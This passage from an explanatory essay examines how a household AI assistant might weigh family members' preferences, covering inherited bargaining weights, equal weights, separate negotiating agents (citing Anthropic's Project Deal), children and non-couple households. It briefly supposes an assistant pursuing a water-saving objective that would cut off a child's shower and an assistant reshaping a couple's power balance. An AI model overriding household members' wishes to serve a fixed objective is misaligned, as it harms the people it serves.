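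Copying these weights means copying the effects of whatever produced them, such as unequal wages or fear of divorce. It may also keep the weights fixed when circumstances change. If Ines found a better job, her influence with her spouse could grow, but the assistant would still give her a weight of 0.4. Updating the estimate from the family's recent decisions would not solve this if the assistant had made many of them, because it would then be measuring its own settings.

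The estimates are also easy to misread, because a household's decisions don't always move in the same direction as the more influential member's preferences. The same paper on portfolio choice shows that a couple can end up investing less in shares when the more influential spouse becomes more willing to take risks.

Equal weights avoid copying inequality, but they are not neutral. They would raise a wife's influence over the assistant's decisions by a quarter if her weight is 0.4. Many people would consider that an improvement, but a company that doesn't know the couple would be intervening in their marriage, and some husbands respond badly when their wives gain control. Equal weights also don't guarantee that both members keep some control. With equal weights on bits, the assistant still chooses plan P.

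The members could choose the weights themselves, but the more influential spouse would probably have more say in that decision too. Encouraging sharing when a family sets up the assistant might help, though a screen in a setup menu is a much weaker intervention than a workshop or coaching programme. Jayachandran and Voena review several attempts to persuade men to share power. A three-hour financial workshop for Indian men working in Qatar increased their wives' role in financial decisions, according to both spouses. Workshops for couples in Bangladesh and a separate coaching programme had no detectable effect on women's power.

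### A separate agent for each member

Designers can avoid choosing weights by giving each family member a separate agent and letting the agents negotiate. Each agent then serves only one person, needs information only about that person's wishes, and can keep what it learns private. The system still needs rules for negotiating and a default thermostat setting for when the agents fail to agree.

Families in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) preferred several agents in different caregiving roles to a single agent devoted to safety. The paper proposes that the agents keep separate memories, share information selectively and ask for consent in conversation, partly to protect teenagers' autonomy. However, the agents had different jobs rather than representing rival family members, so the finding supports the privacy part of the design more than the bargaining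 part.

This design replaces the collective model with a bargaining model, which makes bargaining skill a concern again. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings without consulting them once trading had begun. In two of four parallel markets, the researchers secretly and randomly assigned each person's agent a stronger or a weaker AI model.

For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than the weaker model did, with an average price of about $20. The people it represented also completed about two more deals each. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in these markets, 11 preferred the results they got with the weaker one.

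If Ben paid for a better agent than Ana's, he might therefore gain an advantage in every negotiation without either of them noticing. Ana probably couldn't make up for it by telling her agent to be tougher, since instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for what people had initially asked for. These results come from colleagues selling things like a folding bike, and may not apply to a married couple, because Ana would have years to notice that the heating was always at 21°C.

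Giving both spouses the same model would remove the most obvious inequality, but not differences in the information their agents have. If Ben's account holds the purchase history, his agent starts with more. The fallback setting would still favour whichever spouse prefers it.

### Children

Most of these designs work differently when the household includes a child. If the couple's child has no control under either plan P or plan Q, the lowest score is zero under both, so the rule of maximising the lowest score no longer gives a reason to choose one over the other. If the assistant could raise the child's score, the same rule would make this its first priority. Giving a seven-year-old access to the front door, the oven and her parents' credit card could raise her score by several bits.

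Adding square roots and forbidding losses would both still lead to plan Q, but both have the same problem: more control is not always good for a child. A designer would have to decide which kinds of control to count. Letting Lotte choose her bedroom temperature between 17°C and 20°C seems harmless and would give her something to decide for herself.

Leaving children out altogether also has drawbacks. Many household models, including the main one in *Individual Level Inequality*, count children only indirectly. An assistant that did the same would rely on parents to tell it what their children want, and parents can be wrong about this or have other priorities.

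In Taiwan, 14 parents considered their children's long showers a waste of water. One boy, Ethan, sang in the shower and lost track of time, and sometimes claimed to be cleaning the bathroom so he could stay longer. His mother called it his "happy time", though she stood outside getting angrier. An assistant whose household objective was to save water would presumably have turned the shower off. In another family, an automatic schedule switched off the air conditioning at night, and the daughter woke within minutes and cried. Neither child controlled any settings, but both had preferences that a parent's instructions would have left out.

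### Households that are not couples

Nearly all the economic evidence concerns husbands and wives. Jayachandran and Voena limit their review to opposite-sex couples because there are so few studies of same-sex couples in low- and middle-income countries. They think comparing the two would help show how much of the inequality between spouses comes from one spouse earning more and how much from gender norms. An assistant could use the answer to judge whether a household with two mothers needs the same protections that Ana needs.

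The two-person models also leave out grandparents, adult children and lodgers. One study that Jayachandran and Voena cite found that the resources Indian women receive fall sharply as they get older, which suggests that a widowed grandmother may be the least influential person in the house. Flatmates can move out more easily than family members and have less reason to give up comfort for one another, so findings about couples who share a budget may not apply to them.

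The study of Taiwanese families goes beyond couples by including children, but the researchers spoke to only one parent in 19 of the 21 homes. Ashley and Brandon's home was one of the two exceptions, so the study records both sides of the argument about the water heater.
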